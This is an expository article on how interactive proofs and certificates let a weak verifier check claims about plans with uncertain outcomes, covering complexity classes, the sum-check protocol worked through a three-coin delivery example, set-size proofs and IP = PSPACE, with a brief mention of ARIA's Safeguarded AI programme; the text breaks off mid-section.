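# Interactive proofs and certificates for checking plans under uncertainty

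## Plans with uncertain outcomes and the task of checking them

Automated planning is the part of computer science that studies how to find a course of action that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In the simplest setting, every action has one known effect, and anyone can check a finished plan by stepping through it once. In many real plans, however, a road may flood, a machine may fail, or a patient may not respond to a drug. Such a plan has to branch wherever an action can have more than one outcome. The branches multiply, so even a short plan can have more possible courses than any computer could go through. Interactive proofs and certificates are two ways for a checker with little computing power to confirm a claim about all of those courses at once. In both, a far more powerful party does the difficult computation, and the checker does not have to trust it.

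### Models, policies and three kinds of claim

A plan can be checked only against a description of the world, called a model, which specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available, and the outcomes each action can have. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) defines a model as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a set of goal states, and a function t(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A model with probabilities of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. For some purposes, it is enough to know which states an action can lead to, without the probabilities.

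An explicit model lists every state and every transition, while a succinct model uses variables, together with formulas or circuits that compute how actions change them. Because n true-or-false variables can describe up to 2^n states, a succinct model can be much smaller, even for a toy problem. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. The succinct model takes a few lines, but the explicit model has 1,024 states and its transition function needs 10 · 2^20 probabilities, or over ten million.

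A policy is a plan that specifies an action for each state. A fixed sequence of actions is also a plan, but its actions don't depend on what happens along the way. A succinct model needs a compact policy, since a table with one entry per state would be as long as the explicit model. Liberatore represents policies as circuits and proves that some succinct MDPs have no optimal policy that fits into a circuit of polynomial size, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Checking methods for succinct models therefore apply only to plans that have been written compactly, and the best plan may not be among them.

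A planner can make three different claims for a policy.

Universal success means that the plan reaches its goal under every possible combination of outcomes. Planning researchers call a fixed sequence of actions with this property a conformant plan. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) gives the standard definition, which requires the plan to be executable and to achieve the goal from all possible initial states and under all possible effects of the actions.

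A strong cyclic policy gives a weaker guarantee. It may loop, but from every state it can reach, some sequence of outcomes leads to the goal. If the model has finitely many states and each outcome has a fixed positive probability whenever its action is taken, the policy reaches the goal with probability 1, but it is not guaranteed to do so within any fixed number of steps.

The third claim is a success probability, usually in the form of a threshold: the plan reaches its goal with probability at least θ.

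Littman and colleagues use the example of building a sand castle to show how the form of a plan affects what a planner can claim about its success. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building then works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is none, and a failed attempt may wreck the moat. The fixed sequence "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. A plan that digs up to three times before building, but stops digging once there is a moat, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs 1.75 times on average. A plan that keeps going until the castle stands succeeds with probability 1, but it does not have universal success, because the model allows an endless run of failures.

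### A delivery that depends on three coin flips

A van has to bring a parcel to a customer across a river, and three fair coin flips decide whether it can. The main road is open if x1 = 1, the side road is open if x2 = 1, and the ferry at the end of the side road is running if x3 = 1. The policy sends the van along the main road if it is open and otherwise by the side road to the ferry. The delivery succeeds exactly when

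x1 or (x2 and x3)

holds. Three flips have eight possible outcomes. In four of them the main road is open and the other two flips are irrelevant. In the remaining four the van needs both the side road and the ferry, which leaves one success. The plan works in 5 of 8 outcomes, so its success probability is 0.625.

A customer who asks for a 60 per cent chance of success should accept this plan, but one who asks for universal success should not, because the plan fails when all three flips come up 0. As a plan for a single day, it is not strong cyclic either, since nothing further can happen after a bad set of flips. If the van may try again every morning with fresh flips, the policy becomes strong cyclic, and the chance that the parcel is still at the depot after five mornings is (3/8)^5, about 0.7 per cent.

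Listing the outcomes was easy here because there were only eight. Suppose the route depends on 100 flips. The formula may still fit on a page, but there are now 2^100 outcomes, roughly 1.27 × 10^30, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Random sampling helps in part, since ten thousand simulated deliveries would estimate a success probability near 0.625 to within about one percentage point. But they would be almost no help in checking whether a plan succeeds in every outcome, because a plan that fails in just one of the 2^100 outcomes would almost certainly succeed in every simulation. They also could not distinguish a probability of exactly one half from one very slightly below it.

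### How hard each check is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input, which here is the succinct model together with the plan. Polynomial growth counts as manageable, unlike exponential growth. Each class that matters for plan checking can be illustrated with a question about the delivery.

| Class | What belongs to it | An example from the delivery |
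|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time | Does the van arrive if x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1? |
| NP | Questions where a "yes" has short evidence that is quick to check | Is there any outcome in which the van arrives? |
| coNP | Questions where a "no" has short evidence that is quick to check | Does the van arrive in every outcome? |
| #P | Counting problems: how many candidates pass a quick test? | In how many outcomes does the van arrive? |
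| PP | Questions whether a majority of candidates pass a quick test | Does the van arrive in more than half of the outcomes? |
| PSPACE | Questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Does a policy that loops ever reach the goal? |

All of these problems are trivial with three flips, but the classes describe how hard they become as the number of variables grows. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated quickly into it, so it is among the hardest in the class. P lies inside both NP and coNP, those two lie inside PP, and PP lies inside PSPACE. No one has proved that any of these steps adds harder problems, though most researchers believe they all do.

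Checking that a short plan without loops always succeeds is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single failed run is a short proof that the plan can fail. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that it is also coNP-hard, even for plans with a single step. The proof takes an arbitrary logical formula, lets the unknown initial state be any assignment of true and false to its variables, and defines one action that reaches the goal exactly when the assignment makes the formula false. The one-step plan therefore always succeeds if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable, and recognising unsatisfiable formulas is the standard coNP-complete problem. The theorem assumes that one can tell in polynomial time whether an action has any legal result; without this assumption, the check is harder still. The delivery meets the condition trivially. Checking remains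 hard even when the length of the plan is limited, and *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) gives this as the reason this kind of planning is harder than classical planning.

*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) proves that checking a probability threshold for a short loop-free plan is PP-complete. The hardness proof essentially uses the delivery example with an arbitrary formula in it. The first step moves to each of the 2^n assignments of n variables with probability 2^−n. The second step moves to the goal if the assignment satisfies the formula and to a dead end if it does not. The plan therefore reaches its goal with probability at least 1/2 exactly when at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula. To show membership in PP, the paper takes the tree of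 all possible runs and adjusts it until every branch has the same probability, so that the threshold can be checked by counting branches. The 1997 paper uses the threshold "at least θ" and the longer 1998 paper uses "greater than θ", but the classification is the same. Computing the exact probability is a #P problem, since the probability is the number of successful outcomes divided by 2^n. The two classes are closely related because anyone who could answer threshold questions for every θ could find the exact count by binary search.

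Loops make plans harder to check, even when actions have no random outcomes. With n variables, a policy can pass through as many as 2^n states before it repeats one, as an n-digit binary counter does, so a single run may be too long to write down. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that evaluating looping plans in succinct models is PSPACE-complete. Their proof models any computation that uses polynomial memory. Each state records the contents of that memory, and a single action carries out the next step of the computation. The policy that repeats this action reaches the goal if and only if the computation accepts. Because the action has exactly one outcome in each state, universal success, strong cyclic success and success with probability 1 are equivalent here, so checking any of them is PSPACE-hard.

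The difficulty comes from the model's succinctness. For explicit models, Littman and colleagues place the same evaluation problem, with or without loops, in a class inside P. But an explicit model lists every state, so with 100 variables the input would be too long for anyone to write down or read.

### Provers, verifiers and random questions

Suppose a client lacks the computing power to check a plan, but another party has enough. The more powerful party, called the prover, claims that the plan is good and answers questions about it. The client, called the verifier, is limited to polynomial time and decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier must not assume that the prover is honest or competent.

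Anyone who buys plans from a solver they cannot rerun is in the position of a verifier, and some researchers want the makers of advanced AI systems to act as provers. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe. Dalrymple was also the programme director named in the original thesis of *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA. ARIA described its aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system built from world models and mathematical proofs that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, and it planned a platform for checking proof certificates. The programme changed course in version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026. In it, the present director, Ammann, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than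 before, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof, and puts cybersecurity first. The listed applications still include planning tools whose recommendations carry "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". The work is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a funding call that opened on 4 September 2026 and takes proposals in quarterly cycles, with the first cut-off on 31 October.

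A certificate is a written object that the verifier checks without asking the prover further questions. One outcome in which the van arrives is a certificate that it can arrive. With 100 flips, no one knows a kind of certificate that is short for every true claim that the van always arrives. If one existed, NP and coNP would be equal. Particular plans may still have short certificates, and a ranking function, which assigns each state a number measuring progress towards the goal, can be part of one.

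In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover randomised questions and accepts or rejects the prover's claim based on the answers. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover follows the protocol. Soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. *Interactive Proof Systems*, a set of lecture notes by Mennicke (2026), uses the textbook values of at least 2/3 for completeness and at most 1/3 for soundness error. The exact values hardly matter, because repeating the protocol with fresh random questions can make the probability of a wrong verdict as small as desired.

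Random questions can let a verifier check some claims that seem to have no short written proof. The usual example concerns graphs, which are networks of numbered points and connecting lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one yields the other. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can write down the renumbering. There seems to be no short certificate that they are not isomorphic, and ruling out every renumbering quickly becomes impractical, since 20 points already have more than 2 × 10^18. Mennicke describes a protocol that does not need such a certificate. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its numbering, and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come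 from either, and the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability of about one in a million.

The verifier is convinced but cannot use the exchange to convince anyone else. It already knew the right answers, so it could have written the whole exchange itself, and a third party has no reason to believe the transcript. A certificate is better in this respect because it can pass from a supplier to a client to a regulator, and each can check it independently.

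The protocol would fail if the prover could foresee the questions. More generally, a verifier that uses no randomness gains nothing from interaction, because the prover can work out every question in advance and write down all the answers as a certificate. Mennicke states the theorem that interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier cover exactly NP. With random questions they cover exactly PSPACE (the theorem IP = PSPACE), so they can check universal success, probability thresholds and even policies that loop.

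## How the sum-check protocol verifies a success probability

The claim that the van arrives with probability 0.625 means that it arrives in exactly 5 of 8 outcomes, so a verifier can check the probability by checking the count. The verifier can check threshold claims the same way. If the customer wants at least a 60 per cent chance, the prover states the exact count, and the verifier confirms that 5/8 is at least 0.6 and then checks that the count is correct.

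Mennicke begins with a protocol that is correct but far too slow. The prover splits the count by the first flip into 4 successes with x1 = 1 and 1 with x1 = 0, and the verifier checks that these add up to 5. The prover then splits both numbers by the second flip, and continues until it reaches single outcomes, which the verifier tests itself. If the total is false, the prover must make at least one false claim at every level, since true parts would add up to the true total. The verifier therefore finds the error when it tests the single outcomes. But the number of claims doubles with every flip, so with 100 flips the verifier again has 2^100 outcomes to test. The verifier could avoid this work by following just one randomly chosen half at each level, but a prover could then put the error in only one half each time, and the verifier would have to guess correctly 100 times in a row to find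 it.

The sum-check protocol also splits the count one variable at a time, but it merges the two halves into a single new claim. It can do this because it lets the variables take values other than 0 and 1.

### Turning the formula into a polynomial

Arithmetisation turns a logical formula into a polynomial that agrees with it on all 0/1 inputs. It has one rule for each connective. If a and b are the polynomials for the formulas A and B, then

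- "not A" becomes 1 − a
- "A and B" becomes ab
- "A or B" becomes a + b − ab

In the delivery, "x2 and x3" becomes x2x3, and the whole condition "x1 or (x2 and x3)" becomes

g(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2x3 − x1x2x3.

If all three flips come up 1, g is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only x2 comes up 1, g is 0. The sum of g over the eight outcomes is therefore the number of successes, which is 5.

The polynomial also has values at points where the formula has none. For example, g(10, 5, 7) = 10 + 35 − 350 = −305, which doesn't correspond to any outcome for the roads and ferries. Such points are useful because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a small fraction of the points in a large enough range. An error in just one of 2^100 outcomes, which sampling would miss, therefore changes the polynomial at almost every point in that range.

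Both parties calculate modulo a prime number p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. For example, −305 becomes 83 modulo 97, because −305 + 4 · 97 = 83. This keeps the numbers short, lets the verifier choose among them with equal probability, and still allows division by anything except 0. Mathematicians call such a system a finite field.

The field must be larger than the largest possible count. The numbers 5 and 8 have the same remainder modulo 3, so a proof that the van arrives in 5 outcomes would also prove that it arrives in all 8. Any prime above 8 avoids this for the delivery. In Mennicke's version for a formula of length n, the prover supplies a prime between 2^n and 2^(2n), and the verifier checks in polynomial time that it is prime.

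### The protocol round by round

Suppose g has n variables and degree at most d in each, and the prover claims that the values of g on the 2^n 0/1 inputs add up to S. *The sum-check protocol*, a set of Penn State course notes by Wu, describes the protocol as follows.

1. The prover sends a polynomial q1 in the single variable x1. If the prover is honest, q1 is the sum of g over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
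2. The verifier checks that q1 has degree at most d and that q1(0) + q1(1) = S. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random element r1 of the field and sends it to the prover. The new claim is that the sum of g over the remaining variables, with x1 fixed at r1, equals q1(r1).
4. The two parties repeat these steps for x2, x3 and so on, each time with the latest claim in place of S.
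5. After n rounds every variable has a value. The verifier computes g(r1, …, rn) from the formula, without help, and accepts if the result equals the last claimed value.

In the delivery, the prover claims S = 5. To find the first message, it adds up g over the four settings of x2 and x3. With x1 = 1 the van arrives in all four, and with x1 = 0 in one, so the sum is 4x1 + (1 − x1) = 3x1 + 1. The verifier checks that 1 + 4 = 5 and picks r1 = 10. The next claim is that g(10, x2, x3), summed over the four settings, gives 3 · 10 + 1 = 31. The whole run, modulo 97, looks like this:

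| Round | Claimed sum | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random choice | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3x1 + 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | r1 = 10 | 31 |
| 2 | 31 | 20 − 9x2 | 20 + 11 = 31 | r2 = 5 | −25 = 72 |
| 3 | 72 | 10 − 45x3 | 10 − 35 = −25 = 72 | r3 = 7 | −305 = 83 |

The verifier then computes g(10, 5, 7), gets 83 as well, and accepts. An honest prover with a true claim passes every check, so completeness is 1.

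With three flips, the protocol saves the verifier no work, but the amount of communication and the verifier's work grow slowly as flips are added. In a formula with 100 flips where each variable occurs at most 50 times, every message has at most 51 coefficients, because each occurrence adds at most 1 to the degree in that variable. With a 128-bit prime, the prover sends about 82 kilobytes in total, and the verifier evaluates 100 short polynomials and the formula once. The prover may still need exponential time to compute its messages.

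### Why a false count rarely survives

Suppose the prover claims 6 successes instead of 5. The true first message, 3x1 + 1, would fail the verifier's check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 4x1 + 1, whose values add up to 1 + 5 = 6. This false line crosses the true one only at x1 = 0. The verifier has a 1 in 97 chance of picking r1 = 0. If it does, both lines equal 1, the new claim is true, and the prover can get the false total accepted by answering honestly from then on.

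With r1 = 10, the false line gives 41 but the true value is 31, so the prover must defend another false claim. It might send 20 + x2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41 and which again agrees with the true message only at 0. With r2 = 5, the claim becomes 25, but the true value is 72. The prover could then send 10 + 5x3, which passes the third check because 10 + 15 = 25. With r3 = 7, the claim becomes g(10, 5, 7) = 45. The verifier computes g(10, 5, 7) itself, gets 83, and rejects.

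The general proof uses the fact that a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots in a field. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d. The fact depends on the modulus being prime. Modulo 8, for example, x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7).

Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, prove the bound by induction on the number of variables. With no variables left, the verifier compares two numbers itself, so a false claim never passes. Now take a false claim about n variables. If the prover sends the true polynomial, the sum check fails. If it sends a different one, a random field element r falls on a point of agreement with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements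 in the field. Otherwise the new claim is false and has only n − 1 variables, and by the induction hypothesis it passes with probability at most (n − 1)d/|F|. Adding the two gives

soundness error ≤ nd/|F|,

which is the number of rounds times the degree, divided by the field size. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) describes the usual shortcut to the same result, which is to add up the chances of a lucky escape over all the rounds.

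For the delivery, the bound is 3 · 1/97, or about 3.1 per cent. Two runs with fresh random numbers reduce it to less than 1 in 1,000. In the example with 100 flips and a 128-bit prime, the bound is at most 100 · 50/2^127, or about 3 × 10^−35. In these bounds, d is the highest degree in any one variable. The main theorem of Garvía Bosshard and colleagues instead uses the total degree, which is 3 for the delivery because of the term x1x2x3, so it gives the weaker bound 9/97. They point out that using the degree per variable gives a tighter bound.

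Two details of the protocol are essential, and the first is the degree check. Without it, the prover could claim 6 and send 3x1 + 2 − x1^96. Modulo 97, x^96 equals 1 for every x except 0, so this polynomial agrees with the honest message everywhere but at 0, where it is 2 instead of 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so the verifier would accept the false claim with probability 96/97.

The order of the messages also matters. A prover who knew in advance that r1 would be 10 could send 54x1 + 73. Modulo 97, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and its value at 10 is the true value, 31. But once the prover has committed to a polynomial, the random number need not be secret. In the graph protocol the verifier hid which graph it had picked, but here it sends every random choice openly, which makes sum-check a "public-coin" protocol.

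Public coins also let the prover turn the exchange into a certificate. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover calculates each "random" number from the messages so far, using a fixed hash function that scrambles its input unpredictably. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so a client can pass the transcript on to a regulator. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a prover can try out false messages in private until the hash function produces a number that lets them pass the checks. The certificate is therefore convincing only if no prover has the computing power for such a search. According to Garvía Bosshard and colleagues, sum-check is one of the few interactive proofs for which cryptographers have justified the transformation without treating the hash function as an ideal source of randomness.

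They also list errors in published proof systems. One paper understated the probability that a cheating prover succeeds, and a description of the Fiat–Shamir transformation left some values out of the hash, which made several implementations vulnerable. To rule out similar errors in sum-check, they used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify every step of the proof. They believe this was the first machine-checked analysis of a proof system whose number of rounds grows with the input. Later work can use the theorem without proving it again, as *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) does for a larger protocol that contains sum-check.

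The technique first appeared in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), in a protocol for a different counting problem. The protocol verifies the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, which counts the ways to pair off N boys and N girls when only certain couples are allowed. The verifier keeps a list of claims about smaller and smaller matrices. To combine claims about two matrices C and D, it asks for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. It checks that the polynomial matches the claim about C at x = 0 and the claim about D at x = 1, then replaces both with one claim at a random x. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p above N!, the largest possible count, a false claim passes with probability below N³/p. Lund and colleagues credit Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, with arithmetising logical formulas so that a similar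 protocol could count satisfying assignments directly.

The result surprised researchers, who had generally believed that interactive proofs could do little more than NP and that coNP-complete problems had none. For short plans without loops, the protocol can verify whether the success probability meets a threshold even when the two are too close for sampling to distinguish.

### Outcomes with unequal probabilities

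Real roads are seldom open with probability one half. Suppose the main road is open with probability 0.9, the side road with probability 0.8, and the ferry runs with probability 0.5. The verifier then needs a weighted sum instead of a count. In whole numbers, x1 = 1 has weight 9 and x1 = 0 has weight 1, which the polynomial 8x1 + 1 expresses. For the side road the weights are 4 and 1, or 3x2 + 1, and for the ferry they are 1 and 1. The parties run sum-check on

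g(x1, x2, x3) · (8x1 + 1) · (3x2 + 1).

The successful outcomes have a total weight of 94 out of 100, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.94. The weights raise the degree in x1 and x2 from 1 to 2, which slightly increases the soundness error. They also raise the largest possible total to 100, so the protocol needs a prime larger than 97, such as 101. If the ferry is less likely to run when the side road is flooded, its weight becomes a polynomial in both x2 and x3, but the protocol stays the same.

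There is a second method that needs no weights. A polynomial is multilinear if no variable in it has an exponent above 1, as in g. The average of a linear function is its value at the average input, and when the outcomes are independent this holds for one variable after another. The success probability is therefore the value of the multilinear polynomial at the probabilities themselves:

g(1/2, 1/2, 1/2) = 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 5/8

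g(0.9, 0.8, 0.5) = 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.94

Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) state the equal-probability case as a lemma in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*. When every variable is set to 1/2, the polynomial's value is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. The lemma also holds in a finite field, where 1/2 means the number that gives 1 when doubled. Modulo 97, that number is 49, and g(49, 49, 49) and 5/8 both equal 37.

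The verifier could have used this method to find the success probability of the delivery without a prover. This is possible whenever each variable occurs only once in the formula, because the rules of arithmetisation then produce a multilinear polynomial. When variables repeat, the polynomial is usually not multilinear. For example, the formula "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)" is true with probability 3/8, but arithmetisation turns it into x1x2 + x1x3 − x1²x2x3, which equals 7/16 when every variable is 1/2. Replacing x1² with x1 gives the correct 3/8 and doesn't change the polynomial's value when the variables are 0 or 1. For a long formula, however, the multilinear polynomial may have exponentially many terms, and evaluating it at 1/2 is as hard as counting the formula's satisfying assignments.

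In the protocol of Couillard and colleagues, the prover states the value of the multilinear polynomial at 1/2. The verifier checks this value by working through the formula one operation at a time, with extra steps that check each replacement of x² by x. Every intermediate polynomial has degree at most 2. For a circuit with n variables and m nodes, the soundness error is at most 4nm/|F|. They designed the protocol around binary decision diagrams, a data structure that existing counting programs use. If the variables are independent but have unequal probabilities, the same method works when the prover starts by stating the polynomial's value at those probabilities instead of at 1/2.

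### Plans with many steps

In a plan with many steps, each state depends on the one before. Substituting each step into the next gives a formula in the random flips alone, but its degree can become too large for the protocol to handle. If the rule for one step uses the previous state twice, the degree can double at every step. It could exceed a million after 20 steps, and after 100 the prover could no longer write down a single message. Policies in the form of circuits have the same problem, since many gates may use the output of one gate. Couillard and colleagues note that the degree can grow exponentially with the height of the circuit.

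Extra variables for the intermediate states solve this. Let y stand for a fact about the state after some step, and let f be the polynomial that computes the fact from the previous state, the action and the random flips. The expression

yf + (1 − y)(1 − f)

is 1 if y and f are equal and 0 if they differ, as long as both are 0 or 1. The parties multiply one such factor for every intermediate variable with the polynomial for reaching the goal, and they sum over the new variables as well as the flips. For each set of flips, exactly one sequence of states makes all the factors equal to 1, and every other sequence contributes 0. The sum is therefore still the number of successful outcomes. An intermediate variable occurs only in its own factor and in those of the next step, so its degree does not depend on the length of the plan. Lund and colleagues report that Shamir used "dummy variables" in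 a similar way to keep degrees low, and that Shen later introduced an operator that reduces the degree directly.

The plan in which the van tries again every morning, for up to five mornings, has 15 flips. Five extra variables record whether the parcel has arrived by the end of each day. Of the 32,768 outcomes, 3^5 = 243 are failures, so the prover claims 32,525 successes. The protocol takes 20 rounds, and no variable has a degree above 2. With the prime 32,771, the soundness error is at most 20 · 2/32,771, or about 0.12 per cent. Direct substitution would also work for a plan this simple, but the extra variables would keep the degree low even if each day's rule were complicated. They do not help with a policy that may run for 2^n steps, because the number of variables would then be exponential.

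### Proving that a set is large in two messages

Sum-check takes one round per variable. Lund and colleagues note that the number of rounds can be reduced by any constant factor, but probably not to a fixed number, because a protocol for exact counts with a fixed number of rounds would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. Most researchers believe that this hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes starting with NP and coNP, grows forever.

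Two messages are enough if the verifier only has to check that a set is large. Goldwasser and Sipser published the method in 1986, and Wu works through it with specific numbers in *Interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur games*. Let S be the set of outcomes in which the plan succeeds. The prover claims that S has at least s members, and the verifier should reject if S has at most s/2.

1. The verifier picks a random hash function h that assigns every outcome to one of 2s bins. It also picks a random bin i, and sends both to the prover.
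2. The prover replies with an outcome x.
3. The verifier accepts if the plan succeeds in x and h(x) = i.

A large set leaves fewer bins empty than a small one. If S has at most s/2 members, they occupy at most s/2 of the 2s bins, so the prover has a valid answer with probability at most 1/4. If S has at least s members, we can pick any s of them. Each lands in bin i with probability 1/(2s), and these probabilities add up to 1/2. Because this sum overcounts the cases where several members land in bin i, we subtract the probability that both members of a pair land there, which is 1/(2s)² for each of the s(s − 1)/2 pairs and less than 1/8 in total. The prover therefore has a valid answer with probability at least 3/8.

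The calculation involves only single outcomes and pairs, so the hash function needs to behave randomly just on pairs. A completely random function on 2^100 outcomes would be far too long to send, but functions of the form h(x) = ax + b over a finite field are random enough, and the verifier needs to send only a and b.

Repetition widens the small gap between 1/4 and 3/8. If the verifier sends 1,000 independent questions at once and accepts when the prover answers more than 5/16 of them correctly, each kind of error has a probability below 1 in 2,000. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states the result for any set of inputs that a given circuit accepts, so it applies to the successful outcomes of a plan. A constant number of rounds reduces both errors to any chosen ε, and the verifier runs in time polynomial in the circuit size and 1/ε.

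The factor of 2 between the two cases is also adjustable. *Primes via Zeros* (Garg, Oliveira and Saxena, 2025) remarks that a slightly smaller constant, such as 1.9, would work. To distinguish sets that are much closer in size, the prover can make its claim about lists of outcomes. If one set is 10 per cent larger than another, it has 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times as many lists of eight outcomes, so the original protocol can tell the two apart. The lists get longer as the gap narrows, and for a difference of one outcome in 2^100 they would be too long to use.

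Goldwasser and Sipser wanted to show that a verifier does not need secret random choices, and the graph protocol is a good example. The set of numbered graphs isomorphic to at least one of the two given graphs normally has n! members if the two are isomorphic to each other and 2 · n! if they are not, where n is the number of points. The prover can therefore show that the graphs are not isomorphic by proving that the set has the larger size, and the verifier can make all its random choices in public. Symmetric graphs have fewer distinct numberings, so *Lecture 20* (2025), from a course at the University of Illinois Chicago, counts each graph together with its symmetries to restore the factor of 2.

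An approximate bound is enough for checking a plan when acceptable and unacceptable probabilities differ by a clear factor. If the probabilities are large, the verifier can tell them apart by simulation, without a prover. Hashing is useful for events too rare to sample. Suppose an operator tolerates one failure in a billion deliveries, and an inspector claims that the plan fails at least twice as often. Simulation would need billions of runs to test the claim. In the hashing protocol, the inspector acts as prover, S is the set of failures, and the verifier runs the plan only once for each of its 1,000 questions.

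Hashing also applies to some sets that sum-check cannot count directly, because the verifier needs only a way to check one member, not a polynomial for the whole set. The prover may supply evidence for that check. For example, if the set contains all situations from which some sequence of emergency actions still delivers the parcel, the prover would send a situation together with a sequence that works. Garg and colleagues also use hashing to prove membership itself. A prover could use this to show that, for many weather conditions, the plan succeeds in many of the remaining outcomes.

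The protocol can prove only that a set is large, because a prover can make the set look smaller than it is but not larger. An inspector can therefore use it to show that failures are common, but an operator can't use it to show that they are rare. A similar protocol for upper bounds is unlikely to exist. Even an approximate upper bound on the number of failures would distinguish a plan with none from a plan with one, so the protocol could confirm in a fixed number of rounds that a plan always succeeds. Wu explains that such a protocol for every coNP problem would again imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

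## How IP = PSPACE lets a verifier confirm that a plan always succeeds

A loop-free plan has universal success exactly when none of its outcomes is a failure, so a verifier can confirm universal success by running sum-check on the number of failures. The polynomial for failure is 1 − g. For the delivery, this is

1 − x1 − x2x3 + x1x2x3 = (1 − x1)(1 − x2x3),

which equals 1 when the main road is closed and the ferry route is unavailable too. Its values over the eight outcomes add up to 3.

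Suppose the prover claims that there are no failures. The true first message is 3 − 3x1, because three of the four settings of x2 and x3 fail when the main road is closed and none fails when it is open. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 3 instead of 0, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. The zero polynomial passes the check, but it agrees with 3 − 3x1 only at x1 = 1. The prover therefore escapes detection in this round only if the verifier's random choice modulo 97 is r1 = 1, which has probability 1/97. If the verifier picks r1 = 10, the true sum of the remaining values is 3 − 30 = −27, and the prover has to defend the claim that it is 0. The true second message is then 9x2 − 18, which is zero only at x2 = 2. Over all three rounds, the prover's chance of deceiving the verifier is at most 3/97.

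The method works just as well when failures are extremely rare. If a plan with 100 flips fails only when every flip comes up 0, the failure polynomial is (1 − x1)(1 − x2)…(1 − x100), and the true first message is 1 − x1. The zero polynomial again agrees with it at only one point. With a 128-bit prime, a false claim of universal success passes with probability below 10^−36.

### Why a short certificate is unlikely to exist

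If every plan with universal success had a certificate of polynomial length that a verifier could check in polynomial time, checking universal success would be in NP. Because the problem is coNP-complete, any question in coNP can be translated into a question about a plan, and the plan's certificate would prove a "yes" answer. All of coNP would then be in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" in every problem gives the reverse inclusion, so NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

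*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026), a paper on a self-certifying model checker, applies the argument to formulas that no assignment satisfies. A certificate could be the formula's complete truth table or a resolution proof, which derives a contradiction from the formula step by step. Both can be exponentially longer than the formula, so a polynomial-time verifier could not read them in full. Couillard and colleagues report that, in practice, resolution proofs for complex problems may run to petabytes.

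### Describing a policy with loops by a formula

Sum-check over the random flips cannot handle a policy that may run for 2^n steps, so the verifier needs a description of success in terms of states and the paths between them.

A model with n true-or-false variables has 2^n states, and the shortest path between two states never visits a state twice. So if a policy can lead from one state to another, it can do so in fewer than 2^n steps. *A P Systems Variant for Reasoning about Sequential Controllability of Boolean Networks* (2023) uses this bound to place a reachability problem for networks of such variables in PSPACE. Its algorithm guesses a path one step at a time, storing a few states, a step counter and a flag for each starting state instead of the whole path.

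Listing the reachable states is not a practical alternative, even for a compact policy. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) gives an example in which a policy may reach the goal with any combination of spares left at m − 1 locations. A controller with 2m states can carry out this policy, so when m = 101, a controller with 202 states can lead to 2^100 different final situations.

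A formula can describe very long paths by halving them repeatedly. Let R_k(s, t) mean that the policy can lead from state s to state t in at most 2^k steps. R_0(s, t) holds if s and t are the same state or if, according to the model's formulas, t is a possible outcome of the policy's action in s. R_(k+1)(s, t) holds if there is a midpoint m such that R_k(s, m) and R_k(m, t) both hold.

Written out this way, each level contains two copies of the level below, and R_100 would contain 2^100 copies of R_0. A "for all" avoids the duplication:

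R_(k+1)(s, t) holds if and only if there is an m such that, for all u and v, if (u, v) is (s, m) or (m, t), then R_k(u, v) holds.

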